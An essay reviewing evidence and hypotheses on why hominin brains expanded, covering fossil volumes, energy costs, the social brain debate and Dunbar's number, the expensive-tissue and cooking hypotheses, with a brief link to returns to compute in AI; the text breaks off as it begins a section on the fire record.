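# Why hominin brains expanded, and what that implies about returns to compute in AI

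## How large hominin brains became and what they cost

Hominins are humans and all the extinct species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. The australopiths, upright-walking hominins that lived in Africa from about 4.2 million years ago, had brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. People today have brains about three times that size. Explanations for this growth broadly propose either that larger brains became more useful (for social life, finding food, or learning from others) or that they became easier to sustain. Difficult childbirth may also have limited the growth. Judging these ideas requires knowing when brains grew and what demands the extra tissue placed on the body.

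### The fossil record

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure the cavity that held them. They either make a cast of the inside of the skull and see how much water it displaces, or take the volume from a CT scan. The two methods can differ by a tenth. One skull from Java measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by scan. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives averages for nearly every hominin species, and the table shows the main ones. For comparison, the chimpanzee average is 405 ml.

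| Species | Approximate date | Mean volume | Range | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 387–550 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 ml | 509–687 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *H. erectus*) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 ml | 750–900 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 ml | 780–1,225 ml | 15 |
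| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 1,165–1,325 ml | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 ml | 465–560 ml | 2 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 ml | 1,172–1,740 ml | 25 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 | 426 ml | – | 1 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | before 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 1,285–1,775 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 ml | 1,250–1,730 ml | over 500 |

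Hominin brains are usually said to have tripled in size, which compares *Australopithecus* with people today. From the oldest skull to the Ice Age peak, brain size increased fourfold. The human average then fell by about 11%. Some of the early rows in the table are based on only a few skulls, or on one.

Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so biologists also use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Bigger bodies account for some of the hominin increase, but not most of it. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* links the early expansion, around the time of *Homo erectus*, to changes in body weight, and describes brain growth over the last 500,000 years as more independent of body weight. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, put australopith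 brains at about twice the size expected for their bodies and those of *Homo sapiens* at over five times. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) compared more than 1,400 mammal species in *The evolution of mammalian brain size* and found that brain size varies over six times as much among hominins as among great apes, while body size varies only about one and a half times as much.

Brain growth was also far from universal among hominins. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had an australopith-sized brain when Neanderthals, and perhaps the first *Homo sapiens*, were alive. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species on the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated stone tools with a brain about as big as a chimpanzee's. Tattersall and colleagues think neither belongs in the genus *Homo*. Both species survived for a very long time with small brains, so whatever favoured larger brains in other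 species did not apply to every hominin.

### Jumps or gradual growth

Tattersall and colleagues argue that most of the increase in brain size came with new species. African skulls show no consistent growth between about two million and 900,000 years ago, and then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears, with a brain size of 1,227 ml. On a strong version of this view, brain size need not change within any species. *Through Time and Across Traits* points out that the average for a whole group can rise because its larger-brained lineages survive and the others die out.

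Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analyzed 285 fossil brain volumes and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a phylogenetic comparison, a statistical test across species that allows for their shared ancestry. They split each fossil's age into the average age of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived, and they split body mass the same way. Within a species, individuals that lived later had larger brains. The model showed no tendency for later species to have larger brains for their body mass, which would be expected if new species had brought the growth. The within-species trend was steeper in more recent species, so growth sped up.

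Part of this dispute is about where to draw the line between species. Skulls from Java average 917 ml at Sangiran (1.3 to 1.0 million years ago), 986 ml at Sambungmacan (perhaps 500,000 years ago) and 1,148 ml at Ngandong (about 110,000 years ago). These show growth within a species if they are all *Homo erectus*, but much of that growth becomes a jump between species if Ngandong is a separate one, which Tattersall and colleagues consider possible. Püschel and colleagues reran their analysis under other classifications, including some that merged doubtful species, and the result held, though dividing the specimens into more species would be a harder test. They also lacked body masses for 184 of the 285 specimens, so they drew plausible values a thousand times to check whether the estimates affected the result. Their analysis is still the most careful attempt at the question, and it makes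 gradual growth within species the more likely explanation.

Hominin brain growth was gradual but uneven. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossils into 100,000-year bins and found two bursts of growth, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and another from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each following a long period of little change. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* describes a model by DeSilva and colleagues that puts the first upturn slightly earlier, at about 2.1 million years ago, and *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* puts it at about 2.5 million years ago, when the first *Homo* appeared.

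In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) sorted 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls into eight groups and tested which of six evolutionary processes best fitted the changes in shape and size. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to *Homo sapiens*, undirected random change got 96% of the statistical support, and steady selection in one direction got under 4%. This makes a single steady cause harder to defend, but I don't think it proves that brains grew larger by chance.

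The scoring method penalises directional selection for its extra parameter, and eight groups across two lineages provide little data to offset that penalty. The measurements also come from the outside of the skull, and Hubbe and Harvati do not rule out short bursts of selection. They suggest that some constraint on brain size, possibly an energetic one, loosened as hominins ate more meat and began to cook.

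### The running cost

Large brains are hard to supply with energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy (Gavrilets 2015, *Collective action and the collaborative brain*). Per gram, that is ten times the body's average. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, put the brain's share at 20–25% of the energy the body uses at rest. In newborns the share is over 60%, because a baby's brain is large for its body and still growing. The mother has to supply that energy, first through pregnancy and then through nursing.

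An animal cannot save much energy by using its brain less when food is scarce. The brain's energy use varies only slightly with what it is doing, and Isler and van Schaik note that cutting the supply risks permanent damage. An animal with a larger brain must therefore find more food every day or use less energy on something else, such as muscle, digestion, growth or offspring. Gavrilets adds disadvantages unrelated to calories, including longer parental care and harder births.

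### Would a larger brain still work?

A brain's architecture could also stop working well as the brain grows. Extra tissue would then add almost no ability, however much food was available.

The best evidence so far against such a limit in hominins comes from neuron counts. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so they hold fewer per gram. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist then at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, compared 41 mammal species and found that this is largely not the case in primates. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling the mass of a rodent brain adds only 60% more neurons, whereas an owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice the neurons. A human brain holds 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms.

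The human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. *Understanding the human brain*, by DeCasien, Barton and Higham, reports that humans have about two and a half times as many neurons as great apes, and that the human neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is not exceptionally large compared with those of monkeys and apes, after accounting for overall brain size. The human brain also changed in ways other than size. Modern humans and Neanderthals had brains of similar size, but the modern human brain is rounder, with larger parietal and cerebellar regions. DeCasien and colleagues also warn that the link between brain size and cognitive ability is far from simple, so a neuron count is at best a rough guide to what a brain can do.

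Wiring could still cause problems in larger brains. As a brain expands, its neurons sit further apart, and signals take longer to travel along the axons, the fibres that connect them. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%. Species with larger brains do have thicker axons, but not thick enough to cancel the delay. Wiring also takes up a greater share of a larger brain. Large brains reduce the wiring they need by dividing into specialised areas with few long-distance links between them, but this leaves distant regions less directly connected.

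Shrinking the brain's parts would do little to avoid these costs. Neurons fire by opening protein channels, and heat can open a channel at random. Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, and collaborators calculated that axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres contain so few channels that one random opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the cortex are close to that size.

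These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns at some size, but they do not show that humans have reached it. Elephant brains weigh around five kilograms, so a mammalian brain much larger than ours can at least function. But elephant neurons are larger and more widely spaced than human ones, and 97% of those neurons are in the cerebellum. An elephant brain is therefore a poor stand-in for a primate brain of the same weight, and no primate has a brain that large.

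### Where selection stops

Suppose each brain in a population grew by one gram. The extra gram might help its owners find food or win allies, and so raise more children. Those additional children are its marginal fitness return. Its marginal fitness cost is the number of children lost because the extra tissue must be grown and fed, and because babies with bigger heads are harder to deliver. Average brain size rises while the return exceeds the cost, because larger-brained individuals leave more descendants, and falls when the cost exceeds the return. Brain size settles where the two are equal.

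In symbols, let V(B) be the reproductive benefit of a brain of size B, and C(B) its reproductive cost. Selection favours the B that makes V(B) − C(B) as large as possible, and at that size

V'(B) = C'(B),

where the dash means the change from one more unit of brain. For this to be a resting point, the return must fall below the cost beyond it.

Final brain size alone doesn't show whether brains grew because the benefit rose or the cost fell. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a brain of B grams has a benefit of v × ln B, so that each extra gram helps less than the one before, and a cost of c × B, so that every gram costs the same. Brain size settles where the marginal benefit, V'(B) = v/B, equals the marginal cost, C'(B) = c, which gives B = v/c. A threefold increase could come from tripling v, cutting c to a third, or some mixture, and the fossil volumes would be identical in each case.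 The social brain hypothesis and its ecological and cultural rivals concern the benefit. The expensive-tissue hypothesis (a smaller gut freed energy for the brain), the cooking hypothesis and the obstetrical dilemma (a conflict between a pelvis for walking and one for birth) concern the cost.

In the example, too, a still larger brain would bring further benefits at the point where growth stops, but they would no longer outweigh the drawbacks. The marginal return is the ability gained from an extra unit of brain multiplied by the reproductive success gained from an extra unit of ability. A design limit drives the first factor towards zero. Growth can stop long before that, because food is short, births are dangerous, or being cleverer no longer produces more surviving children. Brains can therefore stop growing even when larger ones would be smarter.

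The recent shrinkage may have happened because the benefit of extra brain tissue no longer justified the energy it used. Tattersall and colleagues propose that symbolic thought, triggered by language, got better results from less tissue, so the largest brains became a metabolic burden. This is speculative, but it is consistent with the idea that a better way of using a brain can lower the return on additional tissue.

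The condition assumes that selection acts on brain size and has had time to reach a balance. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe a model in which selection acts only on fertility, and large brains evolve as a by-product because the two traits are linked in development. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species, partly because some of its settings were fitted to those sizes, but it predicts that *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reached their full brain size much too early. Even in this model, the energy that brain tissue uses and the benefits of learning help determine how large brains become. They do so by shaping development, so a simple balance of marginal return and marginal cost may identify the right causes but misdescribe how they act.

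AI forecasters cite this history because a threefold increase in brain size seems to have accompanied a far larger change in what the species could do. Australopiths made simple stone tools, while their large-brained descendants made spears and shelters and eventually built cities and developed science. If that change came from having more of much the same tissue, then more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) might also bring disproportionately large gains. Forecasters call the improvement from extra compute the "returns to compute". González-Forero and Gómez-Robles make a related comparison from biology, noting that larger brains tend to have more neurons and that enlarging artificial neural networks has been central to the recent advances in AI.

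## Social life, foraging and culture as reasons for larger brains

According to three hypotheses, hominin brains grew because larger ones became more useful. The social brain hypothesis is that the extra tissue helped hominins manage their relationships. The ecological hypothesis is that it helped them find food, and the cultural brain hypothesis is that it helped them learn and store knowledge. Fossils preserve little evidence of relationships or learning, so most tests compare living primates.

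### The social brain hypothesis

The best-known version comes from Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he started from the fact that some habitats force primates to live in larger groups. Animals in larger groups face more harassment from other members, so each needs allies, which it wins and keeps by grooming. Each animal must also track changing relationships, and Dunbar proposed that this takes neocortex. When a group outgrows what its members can track, it becomes unstable and splits. A species can therefore move into a habitat that requires larger groups only if it evolves a larger neocortex.

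Dunbar's data suggested that the hard part of living in a larger group is handling the small cliques that groom one another and join up to form the group, rather than remembering every pair of animals. The number of pairs does grow quickly, from 190 in a group of 20 to 780 in a group of 40.

If this is right, species with larger groups should have a higher neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across 36 genera of primates, the ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in average group size. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the fitted equation as

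log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log R,

where N is average group size and R is the neocortex ratio. Doubling the ratio multiplies the expected group size by about ten. The human ratio is 4.1, roughly 50% higher than any other primate's, and the equation turns this into a group of 148 people, now known as Dunbar's number.

Dunbar then looked for human groups of that size among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. Overnight camps averaged 38 people and tribes averaged 1,155. Villages and clans fell between these, averaging 148 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Dunbar had three levels of grouping to choose from and the prediction had a 95% range of 100 to 231. Other measures of brain size gave predictions from 108 to 249.

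### Dunbar's number

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's calculation with more species and with methods that account for shared ancestry. Their preferred model gave an average human group size of 69, but anything from 4 to 292 was compatible with the data. They concluded that nobody can derive a cognitive limit on human group size this way.

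Dunbar replied in The Conversation's *Dunbar’s number* that his critics had fitted the wrong kind of line. Ordinary least squares treats the brain measurements as exact, and errors in those measurements make the line too flat. Reduced major axis regression, Dunbar's original method, allows for scatter in both brain size and group size. On one dataset, ordinary least squares predicts a group of 71 people, while reduced major axis regression predicts 158. But when Lind and Lindenfors, in *Dunbar’s number is wrong*, followed Dunbar's advice with their own data, the estimate came out too high, at 290.

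In a longer reply, *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, Dunbar argues that primates fall into four bands, each with its own line, and that only the line for apes and humans should be used to predict the size of human groups.

| Source | Data and method | Predicted human group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar | 36 genera, reduced major axis | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | 71 species, Bayesian | 69 | 4–292 |
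| Lindenfors and colleagues | 71 species, generalised least squares | 16 | 2–128 |
| Lind and Lindenfors | All primates, Dunbar's suggested method | 290 | 226–372 |
| Lind and Lindenfors | Monkeys and apes only, same method | 404 | 301–543 |
| Dunbar | Apes and humans only, least squares | 152 | 100–228 |

The estimate of 152 may be less reliable than it looks, because Dunbar appears to have included humans when fitting the line behind it. That would pull the line towards the human value it was meant to predict. The equation for apes alone gives about 140, but it is based on only four genera.

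Dunbar also objects that Lindenfors and colleagues reported the wrong error range. A regression gives a narrow range for the average of all species with a given neocortex ratio (the confidence interval) and a wide range for one new species (the prediction interval). Dunbar swaps these names. He prefers the narrow range because he wants to predict an average for humans. But each data point in the regression is already the average for one species, and humans are one new species, so the wide range is the right one. In Dunbar's own least-squares fit to all primates, the wide range for human group size runs from 26 to 246.

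People may still have networks of about 150 for other reasons. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (Dunbar, 2020) lists averages of 154 for Christmas card lists, 134 for European mobile phone networks and 144 for American wedding guest lists, though email networks averaged 250. These figures don't show that the neocortex limits network size. The social brain hypothesis doesn't depend on the figure of 150, because group life could have enlarged primate brains even if no equation can predict human group size.

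### Diet against social life

Finding food can also be mentally demanding. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it is scattered and ripens at different times, so an animal that remembers where and when to look for it will eat better. On the ecological hypothesis, species that have harder-to-get food or navigate larger ranges should have larger brains.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared 144 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They found that fruit-eaters and omnivores had larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters. Once the model included diet, adding measures of social life did not reliably improve its predictions of brain size.

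Later work again found a role for social life, though not the one Dunbar proposed. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) studied 128 species in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Their model estimated how quickly brain size adapts to a new way of life, whereas standard phylogenetic comparisons assume it adapts at once. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation left after accounting for body size.

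Mating system had the largest effects. Over the 73 million years covered by the family tree, a change from females living apart within a male's range to groups in which both sexes have several mates was associated with a threefold increase in relative brain size. A switch to eating leaves in such groups was associated with a decrease of nearly half, though the margin of error was wide. Doubling group size was associated with a 2.7% *decrease*, which seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

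This supports the idea that complicated relationships favour larger brains, but it is evidence against using group size to measure that complexity. The threefold figure also depends heavily on one event, near the origin of monkeys and apes, when much else about these animals was changing too.

*Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) compared 83 primates and 85 carnivores. In primates, diet breadth (the number of kinds of food a species eats) predicted brain size slightly better than any social measure. Body mass and diet breadth together explained 88.7% of the variation, against 87.7% for body mass and social cohesion (a scale from solitary to always living in groups). The best model included both diet breadth and group size, along with the length of pregnancy, age at weaning and lifespan.

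In that model, doubling group size is associated with a brain about 3% larger. At that rate, tripling brain size would take about 37 doublings of group size, far too many to be plausible. The calculation understates the effect of group size if larger groups also favoured longer childhoods and lives, since the model holds those constant. Even so, larger groups alone probably don't explain why hominin brains tripled in size.

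Among carnivores, Chambers and colleagues found no support for the social brain hypothesis. Bears and the weasel family are mostly solitary, yet they show increases in relative brain size similar to those of the sociable dog family. Species with larger home ranges had a larger cerebellum, but no ecological measure reliably predicted the size of the whole brain.

Dunbar rejects the tests that favour diet. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), he counts more than 50 analyses, all but five of which found that brain size predicts group size. But Lindenfors and colleagues note that most replications reused the same brain measurements, so they are far from independent.

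A better objection is that diet may limit brain size without being the reason for it. Leaf-eaters might have small brains because their diet can't fuel larger ones, and the correlation between diet and brain size would look much the same whether diet was the limit or the reason. Perhaps group life made larger brains useful, and species then needed richer food to fuel them. Dunbar cites four path analyses that support this order by comparing possible chains of cause and effect. But a path analysis of living species can only rank the chains that researchers choose to test, and it doesn't directly show which change came first.

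### Models of what drove the growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, modelled how a growing individual divides its energy among brain, body and reproductive tissue. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, but it produces skills, which bring in more energy. The model predicts adult brain and body size by calculating the pattern of growth that evolution would favour.

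Individuals in the model use their skills on four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, as when finding food; facing nature with partners; competing against another individual; and joining with partners to compete against another group. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix and compared the resulting adults with real ones. Brains and bodies of human size evolved when individuals faced nature alone in 60% of challenges and with partners in 30%, groups competed in 10%, and individuals competed with each other almost never.

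Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and spend less energy on their own brains. This counts against the view that social life in general drives brain growth. But the percentages are the settings that reproduced modern humans, not measurements of how hominins spent their time. They depend on how the model converts brain tissue into skill and skill into food, and those relationships are much harder to measure than the energy a brain uses.

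In González-Forero's 2024 version, described earlier, large brains are a by-product of selection on fertility. Brain size and fertility become genetically linked when individuals face a demanding environment and, apparently, when culture accumulates.

### The cultural brain hypothesis

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, argue that brains grew to acquire, store and manage useful knowledge of any kind, from where to find water to how to handle a rival. Their model's main assumptions are that larger brains are a greater biological burden, that they can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps its owner survive or have more children.

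The simulation followed 50 groups of ten individuals over 200,000 generations. Each individual inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others, with small mutations. Without knowledge, an individual's risk of death rises with the square of its brain size. Knowledge lowers that risk. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members, which gives the next generation more people to learn from.

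This can produce a feedback loop in which larger brains hold more knowledge, and more knowledge makes still larger brains worth having. In most simulation runs, the loop never took off. Takeoff required almost perfect copying between individuals when everyone began by learning alone, but when everyone began by learning from others, copying that kept more than about 85% of the knowledge was enough under a wide range of conditions. Takeoff also needed ancestors who were good at working things out for themselves, because otherwise there was no knowledge to copy. This could explain why social learning is common among animals while culture that builds up over generations is rare.

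The simulation offers another explanation for Dunbar's correlation. The simulated animals don't keep track of relationships, yet species with larger brains end up with larger groups. The correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72 among species that mostly learn from others and 0.42 among those that mostly learn alone. For real primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the link is weak or missing in carnivores because they do less social learning.

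The simulation fits real primates less well on the link between brain size and the length of the juvenile period. The correlation is only 0.17 among the simulated social learners, against 0.61 in real primates, although the two measures of that period differ slightly. The simulation shows that the feedback loop is possible under certain conditions, but not that hominins met them. It also doesn't settle whether cultural learning was a gain that could happen only once.

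### Competitive and non-competitive benefits

A larger brain can help an animal outwit its rivals and gain at their expense, but the animal loses this advantage when their brains grow too. Other benefits, such as being able to learn how to dig up buried roots for food, remain even when everyone's brain grows.

Competition can push brains well past the size that would be best for the population. Take the earlier example, in which a brain of size B brings a benefit of v × ln B and costs c × B. Now add a competitive benefit of s × (B − M), where M is the population's average brain size and s is less than c. Selection stops when v/B + s = c, which gives

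B = v/(c − s).

If s is two-thirds of c, brains end up three times as large as they would without the competition. Everyone's brain is then the average size, so B − M is zero and nobody gains from competing. They would all have more surviving children if everyone's brain were smaller.

The social brain hypothesis involves both competitive benefits, such as deceiving rivals and winning allies against other group members, and non-competitive ones, such as holding a group together against predators. The ecological hypothesis implies mostly non-competitive benefits, except where food is so scarce that one animal's find leaves less for others. The benefits in the cultural brain hypothesis are also mostly non-competitive, because a teacher keeps the skill after passing it on. Knowledge can still be a competitive advantage if the best-informed individuals win most of the mates.

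Both sets of models suggest that non-competitive benefits mattered more for humans. In González-Forero and Gardner's best-fitting mix of challenges, 90% came from nature and were faced alone or with others. In the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, strong competition to reproduce led to larger brains, but populations tended to remain dependent on individual learning, and more of them died out. Culture took off most often when knowledgeable individuals had only slightly more children than everyone else.

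## Food energy and childbirth as limits on brain size

Brains could also have grown because each extra gram of brain came to reduce the number of offspring by less than it had before. This would have happened if hominins found an easier way to feed a large brain or if large-headed babies became easier to deliver.

### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that the human brain is about a kilogram heavier than an average mammal of our size would have, and that brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same weight of muscle. Yet by their figures, people have an ordinary basal metabolic rate (the energy a body uses at rest) for a mammal of that size, so some other organ had to be using less energy than expected.

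The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut make up under 7% of a person's weight but account for nearly 70% of the basal metabolic rate, the energy the body uses at rest. Aiello and Wheeler compared these organs in a standard 65 kg man with those expected in an average primate of the same weight. *Evolutionary implications for human brain development and fatty acid intake* (Mann, 2002) tabulates the results, and *Brains and guts in human evolution* (Aiello, 1997) gives the energy use per kilogram.

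| Organ | Expected mass | Observed mass | Energy use | Change in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.45 kg | 1.30 kg | 11.2 W/kg | +9.5 W |
| Gut | 1.88 kg | 1.10 kg | 12.2 W/kg | −9.5 W |
| Liver | 1.56 kg | 1.40 kg | 12.2 W/kg | −2.0 W |
| Kidneys | 0.24 kg | 0.30 kg | 23.3 W/kg | +1.4 W |
| Heart | 0.32 kg | 0.30 kg | 32.3 W/kg | −0.6 W |
| Total | 4.45 kg | 4.40 kg | | −1.2 W |

The last column is the difference in mass multiplied by the energy use per kilogram. The extra 0.85 kg of brain uses 9.5 watts, or just under 200 kilocalories a day, and the missing 0.78 kg of gut saves the same amount.

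Aiello argues that only the gut could have shrunk enough to offset the energy used by a larger brain. The heart and kidneys have to match the size of the body, and the liver stores the glucose that keeps the brain running. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that people would have to replace 19 kg of it, 70% of the total, with tissue that used no energy.

Gut size depends on diet. Leaves must ferment for a long time in large chambers, while fruit, oily seeds and meat break down easily, so an animal that switches to richer food can manage with a smaller gut. Aiello therefore calls a better diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, because it left enough energy for a larger brain, whatever advantage that brain gave.

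Guts don't fossilise, but ribs and hips give some idea of how much room there was for them. The australopiths had a wide abdomen. A *Homo ergaster* skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya has a barrel-shaped chest and a narrower pelvis, which suggests a smaller gut, and its species had a much larger brain than the australopiths. The smaller gut and larger brain seem to have evolved together, though the skeleton can't show whether the smaller gut freed energy for the larger brain.

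### Brains and guts in other animals

If large brains generally depend on small guts, species with relatively large brains should tend to have relatively small guts. Aiello and Wheeler found this pattern in 18 species of monkeys and apes, with a correlation of −0.69 between relative brain size and relative gut size.

Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) contradicted them with a much larger test in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, which covered 191 specimens from 100 mammal species, including 23 primate species. They compared each organ's size with body weight minus fat, because a fat animal's organs would otherwise seem small. They found no link between brain size and gut size across the mammals, and among the primates alone, larger brains went with larger guts.

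The primate result is shaky. Isler said in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?* that some small-brained primates, such as lemurs, store fat in unusual places like the tail, so the team may have overestimated their lean size. Navarrete and colleagues found that larger-brained mammals carried less fat, and proposed that fat and intelligence are alternative ways of surviving a food shortage. But that pattern was also weak in primates, and humans have both large brains and far more fat than chimpanzees.

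Aiello and Wheeler replied that their hypothesis was about humans and that they had never offered it as a rule for all mammals. They did write in 1995 that a species could meet the energy needs of a larger brain in other ways. But by limiting the hypothesis to humans, they give up some of their own evidence. The correlation across primates was a reason to think that the balance in the human energy budget was more than a coincidence, and according to *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, a re-examination of those data failed to support the correlation. The remaining evidence is the small gut and large brain of a single species.

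Evidence from fish is more favorable to the hypothesis. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found that cichlids from Lake Tanganyika with larger brains had shorter guts. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and the large-brained lines had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

The guppy experiments are the best evidence that such a trade-off can happen, because the experimenters changed brain size themselves and observed the effects. They also show directly how much fitness is lost with each increase in brain size, which is usually only inferred. Still, guppies are cold-blooded and have a much smaller energy budget. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

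In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) looked for trade-offs between the brain and other tissues in scans of 70 women. They estimated that investment in brain tissue reduced investment in other organs and muscle, but the margin of error included no effect and a modest increase. They left out the gut because it moves too much to scan well.

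### A larger energy budget

The hypothesis also assumes that humans have no extra energy to use, and this now looks wrong. Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured how much energy people and apes use in a day. As *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* explains, the subject drinks water labelled with rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide. Researchers compare how fast the hydrogen and oxygen leave to calculate how much carbon dioxide the body produced, and from that how much energy it used.

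A study compared 141 people with 56 apes. After adjusting for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans, according to HealthDay's *Why humans have bigger brains* (2016). The whole human brain uses 14.6 watts, or about 300 kilocalories a day, according to Aiello and Wheeler's figures. The extra energy would therefore cover the entire brain and leave some for having children more often.

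Humans also use more energy at rest. *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) compared humans with other mammals, correcting for body size, body fat and environmental temperature. Monkeys and apes use 30–50% more energy at rest than other mammals of the same size, and humans use 60% more, according to Harvard University's *How humans evolved to be 'energetically unique'* (2024). Correcting for fat matters because fat uses little energy and people carry a lot of it, so comparing by total weight makes human metabolism look ordinary.

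A chimpanzee in a hot climate can't easily use more energy, because it has to get rid of the extra heat. Yegian and colleagues think that sweating let humans be active without using less energy at rest.

A smaller gut may still have freed some energy for the brain. The human gut is small for a primate of our size, and a body can take in more energy while also using less of it elsewhere. But the energy saved by the gut no longer needs to equal the extra energy used by the brain, so their close match in the 1995 energy budget is weaker evidence that the smaller gut made the larger brain possible.

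Hominins also had to find the additional food. Navarrete's team suggested that they managed this through a year-round supply of meat or underground tubers, more efficient walking and, above all, shared child care. An ape mother gets no help and can raise an infant only every five to eight years, Isler told Medical Xpress (2011). A human mother whose relatives feed her and mind her children can have another large-brained baby sooner.

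With these changes, a brain reduces fitness less even if it burns as many calories as before. Using two hundred kilocalories a day might mean one fewer surviving child for a hungry mother but make almost no difference to a well-fed one. Isler and van Schaik suggest that if cleverness is useful to nearly every primate, most of the variation in relative brain size may come from how well each species can avoid this loss of fitness. That would explain why diet predicts brain size so well, but it assumes that the benefits of cleverness are similar across species.

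### The cooking hypothesis

Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, proposes that the crucial change in diet was cooking. Heat makes starch granules swell and burst, so digestive enzymes can reach the starch. It also unfolds proteins and softens tough plant fibre and the connective tissue in meat. The body then absorbs more of the energy in the food and uses less to digest it. Softer food also takes less chewing, which frees hours for other work.

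Wrangham ties cooking to *Homo erectus* (including *Homo ergaster*), which had smaller chewing teeth, a larger brain, and apparently a smaller gut than earlier hominins. It was also less suited to climbing, so it probably slept on the ground, where a fire would have kept predators away. Cooking would explain all of these traits. But slicing meat and pounding tubers with stone tools also make food easier to chew and digest, so the anatomy is evidence of a better diet but doesn't show that the food was cooked.

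Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) quantified the hypothesis in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. Because a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, they could add the neurons' daily energy needs to the body's. They then divided this total by their estimate of the energy a primate of a given size takes in per hour of feeding, which gave the number of hours it must eat each day.

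A gorilla, with about 30 billion neurons, feeds for around eight hours a day and has little time to eat more. On a raw diet, an ape can therefore have a very large body or a great many neurons, but not both. People on the same diet would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to support their bodies and 86 billion neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* probably overcame this limit by cooking.

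*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the formula for food intake comes from only ten primates, most of them plant-eaters, and leaves out meat and fat. This is a serious problem because hominins were eating animals by the time their brains began to grow. Mann notes that African carnivores tend to leave the marrow and brains of large carcasses, which hominins could reach with a stone. Marrow is rich in energy and needs no cooking. The calculation gives good reason to think that a gorilla's diet couldn't support a human brain, but it can't show that hominins got past this limit with fire rather than with meat and marrow.

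### Brain growth and the record of fire

If cooking started the growth in hominin brain size, the use of fire should be at least as old as that growth. The earliest traces are hard to interpret, because a hearth leaves little behind after a million years and wildfires also burn bones and soil.

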